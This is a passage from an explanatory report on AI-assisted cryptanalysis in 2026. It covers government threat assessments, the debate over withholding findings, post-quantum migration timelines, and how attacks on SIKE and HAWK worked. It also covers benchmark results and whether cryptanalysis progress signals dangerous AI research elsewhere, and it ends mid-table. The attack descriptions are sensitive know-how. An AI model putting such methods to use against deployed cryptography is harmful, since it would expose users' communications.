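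### Can both threat assessments be right?

The NSA's warning of a "significant threat" seems to conflict with the statement it signed the same day. British officials and the two companies each described the danger slightly differently. The British prime minister's office agreed that there might be a serious risk, but not an imminent or pervasive one, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

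| Who | Assessment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, 2 December | "a significant threat" | The discoveries and quantum computing together |
| NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office, 2 December | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Recent AI advances |
| British prime minister's office, 3 December | Possibly serious, but neither imminent nor pervasive | Recent AI breakthroughs |
| NCSC, 3 December | "no immediate threat" | The undisclosed discovery |
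| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | The weaknesses they found |

Read strictly, the three US agencies' wording rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. It leaves open an immediate danger to a few systems, or a danger to many systems some years away. The British statements are stronger because they rule out any immediate danger.

The NSA's press release was also written for people with unusual security needs. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out that the agency wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, whereas he does not much care whether somebody can read his Amazon purchase history by then. Long-term secrecy is difficult because an adversary can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it decades later.

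Suppose an organisation needs *M* years to replace its encryption, its messages must stay secret for *S* years, and an attack becomes practical in *T* years. The last message under the old system goes out in year *M* and must stay secret until year *M* + *S*. If *M* + *S* is greater than *T*, the attack will expose some messages that must still be secret.

In a hypothetical case, an attack becomes practical in 20 years, and two organisations each need five years to migrate. A shop that must protect its records for seven years is safe, because 5 + 7 is less than 20, but an intelligence agency that must protect its secrets for 75 years is not, because 5 + 75 is more than 20. Even if the agency could migrate overnight, it would protect only its future messages, not those an adversary had already recorded.

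The two assessments can therefore both be true, as long as nobody can yet carry out a practical attack on a widely used algorithm. The public cannot check whether anyone can. The agencies consulted the companies before making their assessment, so the companies' reassurance three days later adds little evidence. The agencies also described their assessment as "current" and stressed how quickly AI is developing.

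Whitehouse told the public not to worry about their bank accounts because he does not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. Soghoian says that Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories and calls migration a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

### The argument over secrecy

The main argument for withholding the findings is that defenders need time. Maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch the serious software flaws that Anthropic reported this year, so a short delay in publishing could protect most users. But replacing an algorithm takes years, and an attacker with the full method could use it throughout that time.

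Even naming the algorithms might help attackers, because people search harder and more effectively when they know there is something to find. For example, researchers simplified the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within two days of OpenAI's announcement, though they also had OpenAI's proof to work from. The governments and companies have already revealed that AI can find weaknesses in some cryptography in use, but by not naming the algorithms, they avoid telling others where to look.

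Secrecy will work only until somebody else finds the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". Earlier in 2026, different groups reported the same OpenSSL flaws within weeks of each other, and two AI-assisted attacks on HAWK appeared 11 days apart. The likelihood of rediscovery is a good reason to migrate quickly, but it also weakens the case for a long silence. A hostile government that finds the weaknesses by itself loses nothing from the companies' secrecy, while defenders still do not know which systems are most exposed.

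Johnson reports that the companies rejected calls to restrict US AI companies from working on cryptography. They cite Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could hinder academic cryptographers, and the companies did not say whether they would make exceptions.

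Soghoian's first argument against secrecy is that outsiders have not checked the findings. Academic cryptographers have largely kept quiet about them. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised secrecy, and may lose access to information about the most important event of their careers if they speak. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, had published one short statement and did not link to it from its home page. Soghoian considers the NSA the most useful source of technical information so far, though many cryptographers distrust the agency.

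Secrecy also concentrates knowledge, and the power to act on it, in a few organisations. The two companies decided what to disclose and when, in close consultation with the US government. Their statement mentions nobody else being involved. They can protect their own most exposed systems first because they know where the weaknesses are.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the public about security flaws it discovers. Soghoian argues that the process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions because a mistake could harm the economy. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, but accepts that only people with access to classified information can answer.

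Partial disclosure caused alarm in the first week. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote on social media that the company had been briefed on something, that it was "a big deal" and that people should not ignore it. Prince then backed off and advised people to follow the NSA's guidelines, and alarming newspaper stories followed (Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*). Some people online feared that banks and large parts of the internet would become vulnerable within days or weeks. Soghoian worries that panic will push organisations into upgrades like those for Y2K in the late 1990s, but without the years of planning and testing, and that important systems will fail as a result.

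Hurst partly answers the critics by arguing that organisations do not need to know which algorithm is affected to decide what to do, because they already have to move to the post-quantum standards. This is persuasive for an organisation that has barely started migrating. It helps less if the organisation has thousands of devices and a limited budget, because it has to decide which devices to replace first and whether an older algorithm is safe to use in the meantime.

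Companies have options between silence and full publication. In April, Carlini and colleagues published hashes of their secret reports on software flaws, but the December statement includes none. Hashes would prove that the companies had written up the findings by a certain date, though not that the findings were correct. An outside panel could check correctness in confidence. Anthropic showed CIRG the lattice papers early, and CIRG could publish its assessment because the papers were about to become public. A panel reviewing secret findings could tell the public much less.

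### Protecting data that someone has already recorded

The recommended response is the migration that many organisations had already begun because of quantum computers. The most urgent part is encryption of data that must stay secret for a long time. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting such data, and President Trump's June executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, cites the same danger as a reason to act. Hurst points out that even if an organisation upgrades both ends of a connection next year, anyone who recorded today's traffic will still have a copy.

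Hurst therefore recommends adopting hybrid key exchange now for traffic that must stay confidential for years. The two computers use an established public-key method to agree on one secret and ML-KEM to agree on another. They feed both secrets into a hash function and use the output as the key for the symmetric cipher that encrypts the traffic. An attacker who recovers only one secret cannot calculate the key, so the connection remains safe as long as either method holds. If one method fails, the connection is only as secure as the other, so people still need to replace the broken method, but the hybrid gives them time to do it.

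Much of this has already happened without users noticing. According to Whitehouse, as reported by Martin, post-quantum encryption protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. People who use reputable online services and let their devices update automatically will get the rest of the upgrade without doing anything. The US has also made hybrids easier for government suppliers to adopt. According to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, NIST confirmed in October that products using hybrid key exchange can pass validation under FIPS 140, its standard for testing cryptographic products.

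An attacker who records a digital signature today gains no secret to read later, so organisations can safely replace their signature schemes after their encryption schemes, provided they finish before anyone can forge signatures. Once forgery becomes practical, an attacker can impersonate a server or sign a malicious software update. If the attack runs on ordinary computers, the attacker does not need to wait for a quantum computer.

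### Why replacement takes years

Signatures also take longer to replace, because many organisations have to coordinate the change. Browsers and other programs accept a website's certificate because it leads back to a root authority they trust. Hurst explains that adding a new post-quantum root is not enough, because any program that still trusts an old root is exposed if an attacker can forge certificates under it. Operators therefore have to remove the old root, and they cannot do so without disruption until the servers and software publishers that depend on it have moved off it.

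Hardware can be harder still to change. Some systems the NSA is concerned with stay in service for decades. A device may check its own software updates with an algorithm that nobody can change without replacing the circuit board. Hurst suggests that buyers ask about this before signing a contract. The NSA likewise warned that equipment bought without post-quantum protection could need costly replacement later.

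An earlier security upgrade, DNSSEC, shows how slow adoption can be. It adds signatures to the system that translates website names into network addresses, so that attackers cannot redirect visitors unnoticed. After publishing guidance and running a pilot, the US government told its agencies to adopt DNSSEC by December 2009. Nearly 17 years later, NIST's scans still find federal domains without signatures.

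Governments had therefore set their post-quantum deadlines years ahead, and most of those deadlines have not changed since the December announcements.

| Who | What must change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers to US national security systems | New purchases must use post-quantum algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
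| US federal agencies | Key exchange in high-value systems | 2030 |
| UK organisations | Highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Signatures in high-value systems | 2031 |

The 2030 and 2031 dates for US agencies come from the June order. Press accounts disagree about when agencies must finish everything else. Matishak and Martin give 2035, but Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the order moved the final deadline up to 2030. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), applies the earlier dates to certain uses in high-value systems.

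On 27 October, NIST published a timetable in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). It discourages the older public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallows them after 2035. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reports the final date. Five weeks later, NIST said it would soon release a faster schedule. The NCSC has kept its own dates and still recommends a measured approach for most users, but Whitehouse said the discovery should end any suggestion that the deadlines are optional. Some organisations had defended delay by arguing that powerful quantum computers might never arrive.

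### Preparing for the next replacement

Organisations that treat this migration as a single job may have to repeat all of it if someone finds a weakness in the new standards. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) makes agility part of the migration for this reason, and because cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. The first step is to find out which algorithms an organisation uses and where, which many do not know. The NSA's advisory also begins with this inventory, then tells operators to modernise their certificate management systems, decide what to do about equipment they cannot patch, and move web connections to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures them.

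Agility also takes practice, because an untested replacement procedure may fail when needed. Hurst wants operators to build ways of changing algorithms and to use them routinely on live systems, so that the next change does not cause an outage. Some equipment will never be able to change algorithms, and its owners will have to isolate or replace it.

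## Could matching known methods to open problems erode the assumptions?

Organisations may have to replace their algorithms again soon if language models keep finding attacks as they did in 2026. How soon depends partly on how many attacks need no new mathematics, only somebody to apply a known method to a scheme on which nobody has tried it. The argument that many such attacks remain has four premises:

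1. Cryptography has many methods of attack and many schemes, so the number of possible pairings is very large.
2. Experts have tried only some of the pairings, because there are few experts and most of them specialise.
3. Machines make each trial cheap.
4. Some of the untried pairings work.

If all this is true, machines will find pairings that work. A trial takes little effort only if the result is easy to check, which is true of attacks that anyone can run but not of attacks that exist only on paper, such as the one on seven-round AES. The forecast depends mostly on how many untried pairings work, which nobody knows.

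Erosion is a steady loss of security margin. Each new attack removes a few bits of security or reaches another round of a cipher, and users can see the trend and move to longer keys in time. A sudden break gives no such warning, because a single attack makes an apparently safe scheme useless. RSA has eroded for decades as factoring has improved. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that AI coding agents helped to factor RSA-260, which has 862 bits, and sixteen days later a challenge number of 896 bits. Both are still far shorter than the 2,048-bit keys in use. The agents rewrote an existing algorithm to run on many graphics processors and needed no new mathematics.

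### SIKE and a theorem from 1997

The 2022 break of SIKE, a post-quantum scheme, is the clearest published case of an old theorem breaking a new scheme. SIKE used a key exchange called SIDH, proposed by David Jao and Luca De Feo in 2011. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) describes the exchange as a pair of secret walks on a huge map. Each location on the map is an elliptic curve, and functions called isogenies lead from one curve to another. Alice and Bob each take a secret walk from the same curve and publish the curve where it ends. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's end curve. Both arrive at the same curve, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper sees where the first walks end but not their routes. To make the second walks work, Alice and Bob also had to publish where their first walks sent certain reference points on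 the starting curve.

Thomas Decru was trying to extend SIDH to another kind of cryptography. When that failed, he suspected that his approach might work as an attack on SIDH. He and Wouter Castryck searched the literature and found a theorem that the number theorist Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Castryck said that it was "almost immediately applicable" and that they had the attack in one or two days.

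Chagas (2022), in *Mathematical theorem used to crack US government encryption algorithm*, explains Kani's theorem by comparing an elliptic curve to a doughnut with one hole. Kani studied how to glue two of these doughnuts into a shape with two holes. The 1997 paper works out exactly when the gluing fails and leaves two doughnuts that touch at a single point.

Castryck and Decru turned that failure into a test. The attacker guesses a small piece of Alice's or Bob's secret walk, combines two curves into a surface, and uses the guess and the published points to follow a path of further surfaces. The last surface splits into two curves if the guess is right, and almost never does if it is wrong. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, counts about *p*³/2880 surfaces that do not split and *p*²/288 that do, where *p* is a large prime that the scheme fixes in advance. A random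 surface therefore splits with a probability of about 10/*p*, which is about 2^-430 in the smallest version of SIKE, where *p* has 434 bits.

The secret is a string of base-3 digits, which the attacker usually recovers one at a time. For a string of 100 digits, this takes at most 300 tests, whereas trying every string would take 3^100. According to Castryck and Decru's *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023), the best earlier general attack on an ordinary computer needed about *p*^(1/4) steps, or roughly 2^108 for the smallest version, while their first program took 62 minutes.

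SIKE's security margin had not been eroding before the attack. Researchers had found that the attacks known by then took more computing resources in practice than the designers had assumed, and the designers had responded by making the keys smaller. NIST moved SIKE to the fourth round of its contest on 5 July 2022, 25 days before the new attack appeared.

Earlier research had given another kind of warning. In *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Maino, Martindale and colleagues describe a line of papers, beginning with Christophe Petit's in 2017, that used the published reference points to attack variants of SIDH. None of those attacks worked on SIKE. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* also cites *How to not break SIDH*, a 2019 paper by Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny, presented at a conference for failed research. Three years later, both helped develop a faster version of the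 successful attack.

The theorem was 25 years old, and Kani told Chagas that the original problem "had nothing to do with cryptography". The new part was seeing that the published points supplied what the theorem needed. This took two specialists a couple of days once they had the theorem, but nobody had made the connection in the 11 years since Jao and De Feo proposed SIDH. Even Kristin Lauter, who helped to develop isogeny-based cryptography and had also worked on the surfaces in the attack, missed it and told Quanta "shame on me".

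SIKE thus supports the premise that experts leave workable pairings untried, but it also shows how hard it is to list the pairings in advance. A catalogue of known attacks would not have included Kani's theorem, so a machine working through one would not have found it there. Jao was surprised that anyone would study surfaces, which are more complicated, to learn about curves, but Kani says this was the strategy behind the original work in the 1980s. Thomas Prest, a cryptographer at PQShield, told Quanta that an object can have no obvious structure from one perspective and exploitable structure from another, and that the hard part is to identify the right perspective.

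### How much of the HAWK attack was new?

In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles showed that a hidden symmetry of the lattice would weaken HAWK. Finding one was the only missing step, and that problem had been public for about a year when Mythos Preview solved it.

The choice of symmetry looks easy in hindsight. HAWK's number system has three symmetries that cancel themselves out when applied twice, and anyone who had thought of the construction could have tried all three in an afternoon. Attacks of this type had used only one of them, complex conjugation, since 2002, when Craig Gentry and Michael Szydlo limited a related method to it. Straznickas and Weis point out that the third symmetry, which combines complex conjugation with the one Mythos Preview used, would have worked just as well. With complex conjugation alone, the same construction produces a lattice with 3*n*/2 dimensions instead of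 *n*, which helps an attacker much less.

But the model needed a construction that no earlier paper contained, a set of equations that an attacker can write down from the public key alone and whose solutions include the hidden symmetry. Ducas's proof that his algorithm always makes progress fails on the new lattice, so Straznickas and Weis adapted an argument that Bambury and Nguyen had published in 2024. In its report on the second round, NIST had encouraged more analysis of HAWK's assumptions but noted that earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's number system.

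Both attacks connected mostly known parts in a new way, and the resulting losses were sudden rather than gradual. SIKE lost all its security at once, and HAWK-512 lost at least 42 bits of security in one step, after years in which its estimated security had barely changed.

A series of sudden breaks can still narrow the range of assumptions that designers can choose from. In the round before SIKE fell, Ward Beullens broke a signature scheme called Rainbow in a weekend, also after looking at the underlying problem from a new angle. Quanta notes that SIKE and Rainbow both relied on different mathematics from most other entries. Their loss did not weaken the surviving schemes, but it left fewer alternatives if lattice-based schemes fail.

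### How many trials would succeed?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the forecast depends on the success rate. Suppose there are 200 methods and 300 schemes, which makes 60,000 pairings, and that experts have tried 10,000 of them. A machine tries the other 50,000 for $1,000 each, or $50 million in total. The expected number of attacks is 50,000 times the success rate per trial.

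| Success rate per trial | Expected number of attacks | Average cost per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | $1 billion |

The number of methods, the number of schemes and the price are the same in every row. At the highest success rate, cryptographers would have more attacks than they could check, while at the lowest there is a 95% chance that the $50 million would produce none. Doubling the number of untried pairings would only double the expected number of attacks, but the success rates in the table differ by a factor of 10,000, and the four premises don't rule out any of them.

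Anthropic reported that its HAWK and AES results cost roughly $100,000 each, which happens to match the top row. That figure covers only the two successful projects. Anthropic says it then broadened its search and began to find other attacks, but it doesn't say how many ciphers it tried or how often the model found nothing. If it had needed 20 projects at $100,000 each to get those two results, the average cost per result would have been $1 million. Counting the whole search can make a large difference. The search for software flaws in OpenBSD cost hundreds of times as much as the single run that found the most serious one.

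The published record may also be missing successes. In October, Birch pointed out that a list of 376 papers that OpenAI had released included no cryptography. This could mean that the company had found nothing or that it had not published what it found. Anthropic and OpenAI have since confirmed that they are withholding some weaknesses, so nobody outside the companies can calculate a rate from announcements.

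CryptanalysisBench does count failures. Its test set includes 142 schemes for which Fluri and colleagues knew of almost no practical attacks. Five models, each given two runs per scheme, together broke 14 of them at full strength. Ten broke because of mistakes in the sample code and two because of gaps in the written specification. Only two of the 142 (about 1.4%), SpoC and KINDI, had flaws in their design. Two models found SpoC's flaw and one found KINDI's, so between three and six of the roughly 1,400 runs uncovered a design flaw, a rate of 0.2% to 0.4%.

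That rate cannot go into the table as it is. A run lasted up to two hours, and in that time the model could try several methods or none seriously. The benchmark also counts only finished attacks, so the AES result would have scored nothing. And most of the schemes were eliminated early from NIST's contests, so specialists had less reason to study them than to study the ciphers people use.

### Why more trials may not mean more attacks

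The calculation treats every trial as independent, but models tend to succeed and fail on the same schemes. The benchmark also includes 49 schemes with known practical attacks, and the five models each broke between 32 and 42 of them. All five broke the same 24 schemes, and all five failed on three others. If their successes had been independent, they would have broken only about 11 schemes in common, and it would have been very unlikely for all five to fail on even one. Once several models have failed on a scheme, another attempt by a similar model is less likely to succeed than the average rate suggests.

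Correlation between trials does not change the expected number of attacks, but it can make finding none much more likely. In the middle row of the table, the expected number is five. If the trials are independent, the chance of finding none is below 1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that machines are capable of the kind of insight these problems require, in which case they find 50 attacks, and a 90% chance that they are not, in which case they find none. The expected number is still five, but the search will probably find nothing.

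Extra time has a similar limit. Fluri and colleagues gave Claude Mythos 5, the best of the five models, 16 hours per task instead of two. Among the schemes with no known practical attack, it then solved 57 tasks that it had previously failed, most of them on weakened versions. In about 49 of the 57, it had already found the weakness in the shorter run and only lacked the time to exploit it. It broke nine more schemes at full strength, mostly because of mistakes in the code. No model could break SIKE in two hours, but Mythos 5 broke it after 8.9 hours with Castryck and Decru's published method. People had already matched that method to SIKE, so the model only had to carry out the attack, which is much easier than finding the match.

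AIMer, a signature scheme that won a Korean contest, is a better test of discovery because researchers published an attack on its core in May 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs. The attack assumes that someone uses one secret key with several different public numbers, and it gets harder with fewer of them. The researchers' simpler method, which uses a standard technique, needs about 109 of these numbers, while their main contribution, a new algebraic method, needs only 11. None of the six models that Fluri and colleagues tested rediscovered the new method, but two found a shortcut that is not in the paper and lowers the simpler method's requirement to about 24.

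The most-studied ciphers have lost little security, and AES-128 still has its three-round margin. If Aumasson is right that nearly all attacks on symmetric ciphers are forms of differential cryptanalysis, there are few distinct methods to pair with these ciphers, despite the many names. That would make the first premise weak for symmetric cryptography. Specialists seldom publish failures, so many pairings that look untried may have failed in private, and a machine that works from the literature would repeat them.

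Finally, a search that finds nothing can raise confidence in a scheme. If 300 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than about 1% of the time. In Cryptography Engineering, Green hopes that machines will test the problems behind post-quantum schemes much more thoroughly than people could, and that most of them will survive. But attempts by similar models are, again, not independent, so 300 failures may be only as informative as a few independent ones. The attempts also have to be serious, and Mythos Preview's first attempts on AES were not.

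Such confidence can mislead, as it did with HAWK. Van Gent and Pulles thought their paper gave reason to trust one of HAWK's assumptions, provided that HAWK's main problem was hard. A year later, an attack on that problem used their method as its last step.

### The schemes that few people have studied

AES's record is weak evidence for the security of ciphers that have received much less attention. Anthropic writes that many ciphers in modern systems have had less scrutiny than they deserve and may contain serious weaknesses that language models will soon be able to find. The two design flaws in CryptanalysisBench show what such weaknesses can look like.

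SpoC was an entry in NIST's contest for lightweight ciphers, which are meant for small devices. One version skips its initial scrambling step when there is nothing to encrypt, so an attacker can recover the key by comparing the output in that case with one ordinary output. Earlier published attacks had worked only on shortened versions, or had needed a great deal of data against a smaller variant. Understanding the flaw takes no advanced mathematics, so it most likely went unreported because few people had looked.

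KINDI, an encryption scheme from the 2017 post-quantum contest, omits a check used in many schemes of its type. In those schemes, the receiver decrypts a message, encrypts it again and checks that the result matches what arrived. This stops an attacker from learning the key by sending slightly altered messages and watching how the receiver reacts. KINDI's designers left out the check to save time because they thought they had proved that only one ciphertext could lead to any given key. Mythos 5 found that the proof was wrong and that some altered ciphertexts gave the same key. The attack was standard, but the mistaken proof had given people a reason not to try it.

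The success rate therefore probably varies widely between schemes, and an average over all of them would be too high for AES and too low for a cipher that only its designers have examined. The harm varies in the opposite direction, because most traffic depends on a few heavily studied algorithms, while SpoC and KINDI never became standards. A single successful pairing involving a cipher in equipment that nobody can update could do far more damage than many involving schemes like those two.

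The rate also changes as models improve, so a later model may succeed where an earlier one failed. On the 49 schemes with known attacks, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none, Sonnet 4.5 broke nine, Opus 4.6 broke 30 and Mythos 5 broke 42. Much of the improvement was in execution. Sonnet 4.5 often named the right attack but could not turn it into a working program. Better execution is enough to exploit weaknesses like SpoC's. It is less clear that it helps a model see the relevance of a result like Kani's theorem. The AIMer test, though small, suggests that this ability lagged behind execution in the summer of 2026.

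Failed searches are only limited reassurance, because nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard. Green has the same doubt even about RSA, the oldest public-key scheme in wide use.

On the published evidence, the argument is strongest for neglected schemes and for newer public-key problems, which have structure that old theorems can exploit, and weak for established symmetric ciphers. Where it holds, users would probably lose whole schemes with little notice, so they could not rely on seeing security margins shrink in time to lengthen their keys.

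### Minicrypt

The most extreme outcome would be the loss of all public-key encryption while symmetric ciphers survived. Russell Impagliazzo, who later co-proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis that an AI system disproved this year, named this possibility in 1995. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, he asked which hard problems could be useful for cryptography and described five worlds we might live in. The worlds differ in how hard it is to solve NP problems, whose solutions are quick to check. The table follows the summaries in Computational Complexity's *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004) and Portela (2016), *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*.

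| World | What is true there | What cryptography can build on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | NP problems are easy | Almost nothing |
| Heuristica | NP problems have hard cases, but typical cases are easy | Almost nothing |
| Pessiland | Typical cases are hard, but one-way functions do not exist | Almost nothing |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Symmetric ciphers, hash functions and signatures |
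| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | All of the above and public-key encryption |

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. In Pessiland, people can easily create hard problems but cannot create one together with its solution. Those problems are useless for encryption, because the owner of a key has to know a solution that everyone else lacks. In Minicrypt, people can create both, so those who share a secret key can encrypt with it, but two strangers cannot agree on a key while somebody listens.

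Life in Minicrypt would be inconvenient but workable. Digital signatures would survive, because designers can build them from hash functions alone. People who wanted to communicate privately would have to exchange keys beforehand. A group of 1,000 people would need 499,500 keys for each pair to have its own. If each person instead shared one key with a central server that arranged every conversation, the group would need only 1,000 keys, but whoever ran the server could read all the messages. Mobile networks already work with a key that the operator shares with each SIM card, but a customer visiting an online shop for the first time has no such key.

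Nothing published in 2026 shows that we live in Minicrypt. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is compatible with all five worlds. The attacks on public-key schemes have affected only narrow families of schemes. Maino and colleagues note that the attack on SIDH does not affect isogeny schemes that publish no reference points, such as CSIDH and SQISign. The attack on HAWK does not work on Falcon, and three of Anthropic's November papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

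Attacks could never prove that we live in Minicrypt, because somebody might still invent a new public-key scheme after every known one had been broken. At first, users would not notice the difference between Minicrypt and a world where only the known schemes had failed. If every public-key scheme in their software failed within a few years, they would have to exchange keys in advance until cryptographers found a replacement and had studied it long enough to trust it. Green considers this an ideal time for machines to become good at cryptanalysis, except if we live in Minicrypt, because the current migration would then have no secure public-key scheme to move to.

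## Does progress in cryptanalysis warn of dangerous research in other fields?

Organisations can survive a broken cipher if they have time to replace it. A misused discovery in biology could be harder to contain, and AI systems that improve AI could speed up every other kind of research. The attacks of 2026 would be a useful warning if machines master cryptanalysis well before they master those fields, but much less useful if cryptanalysis is just unusually easy to automate.

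### What makes a good early indicator

An early indicator of dangerous research has to change before the harm occurs and for the same reasons, and it should seldom change otherwise. Coal miners, for example, used to take canaries underground because carbon monoxide harms both birds and people, and the birds collapse sooner. The birds would have been of little use if they had also collapsed whenever the tunnel got cold.

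False alarms matter more than people tend to expect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that machines will carry out dangerous research in some other field within two years, and a 90% chance that, if they do, a jump in cryptanalysis will come first. How much a jump should worry us then depends on how likely one would be if no such research were coming. These numbers are invented, and the second column is calculated using Bayes' rule.

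| Chance of a jump if no dangerous research is coming | Chance of dangerous research after a jump |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 20% |

In the last row, the jump is equally likely either way, so it provides no information.

### Why cryptanalysis might move first

Cryptanalysis needs no laboratory, many of its results are quick to check, and each can be compared with decades of earlier results. The findings also matter for security, so companies and governments have a reason to keep testing.

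The same features make cryptanalysis easier to automate than most research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Training a model on thousands of weakened ciphers could raise its cryptanalysis score without making it better at choosing what to study.

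Cryptanalysis can also appear to advance suddenly because more people are looking for weaknesses, somebody bought more processors, or a company decided to publish. The recent factoring records came from running a known algorithm on many graphics processors, so they are poor evidence of a general advance in research ability.

There is some evidence, however, that progress in cryptanalysis and in other fields has a common cause. The models that attacked HAWK and AES were general-purpose, and each newer Claude model in CryptanalysisBench broke more of the schemes with known attacks. Anthropic says that within a year language models went from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed in years of review. In the last few months of that year, models also solved open problems in mathematics, including several posed by Paul Erdős. This suggests that broad improvements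 in reasoning and coding helped in both fields. But in mathematics, as in cryptanalysis, people or software can check the answers, so these results are only weak evidence about fields where they can't.

### Biology has to pass through a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether skill on paper carries over to laboratory work. For up to eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type that researchers use to deliver genes. The team randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading language models without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance.

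Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people (6.6%) in the internet group, who worked without them. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the language-model group's success rate to the internet group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6. More of the language-model group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

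Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the steps, even when they did not finish. Yet the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

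Models of that generation had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, so anyone relying only on those scores would have expected a larger effect. The trial ran between June and August 2025, and newer models are far more capable, so it is weaker evidence about the present. It also tested whether novices could follow procedures, and a trained biologist might gain more from a model that proposes new ideas.

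A jump in cryptanalysis could therefore warn that machines are getting better at the reading, calculating and designing involved in biology. It would not show whether anyone can grow the cells. The need for laboratory work probably makes biology advance later than cryptanalysis, which gives the warning some value, but it could also keep biology well behind however well machines reason.

### How researchers measure progress in AI research

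AI research needs no wet lab, and parts of it are as easy to score as an attack on a cipher. For example, an agent trying to make a small model train faster can measure the result by timing the training run. It is much harder to score how well an agent decides which question is worth asking, or whether an experiment answers it.

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to the model. It then fits a curve, which in simplified form is

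chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *h* were 27 hours and *b* were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person under seven hours. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people do.

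In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 20 November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

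The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the older test had few long tasks. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026) adds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal multiples are not equally hard, since going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

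Horizons are also shorter on real work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear goals, while most real work depends on context and other people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmark scores with data from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Performance also varies a great deal within AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but only 25% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

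### Which field moved first?

The table puts some of the main public milestones side by side.

| Field | 2025 | January to July 2026 | August to early December 2026 |
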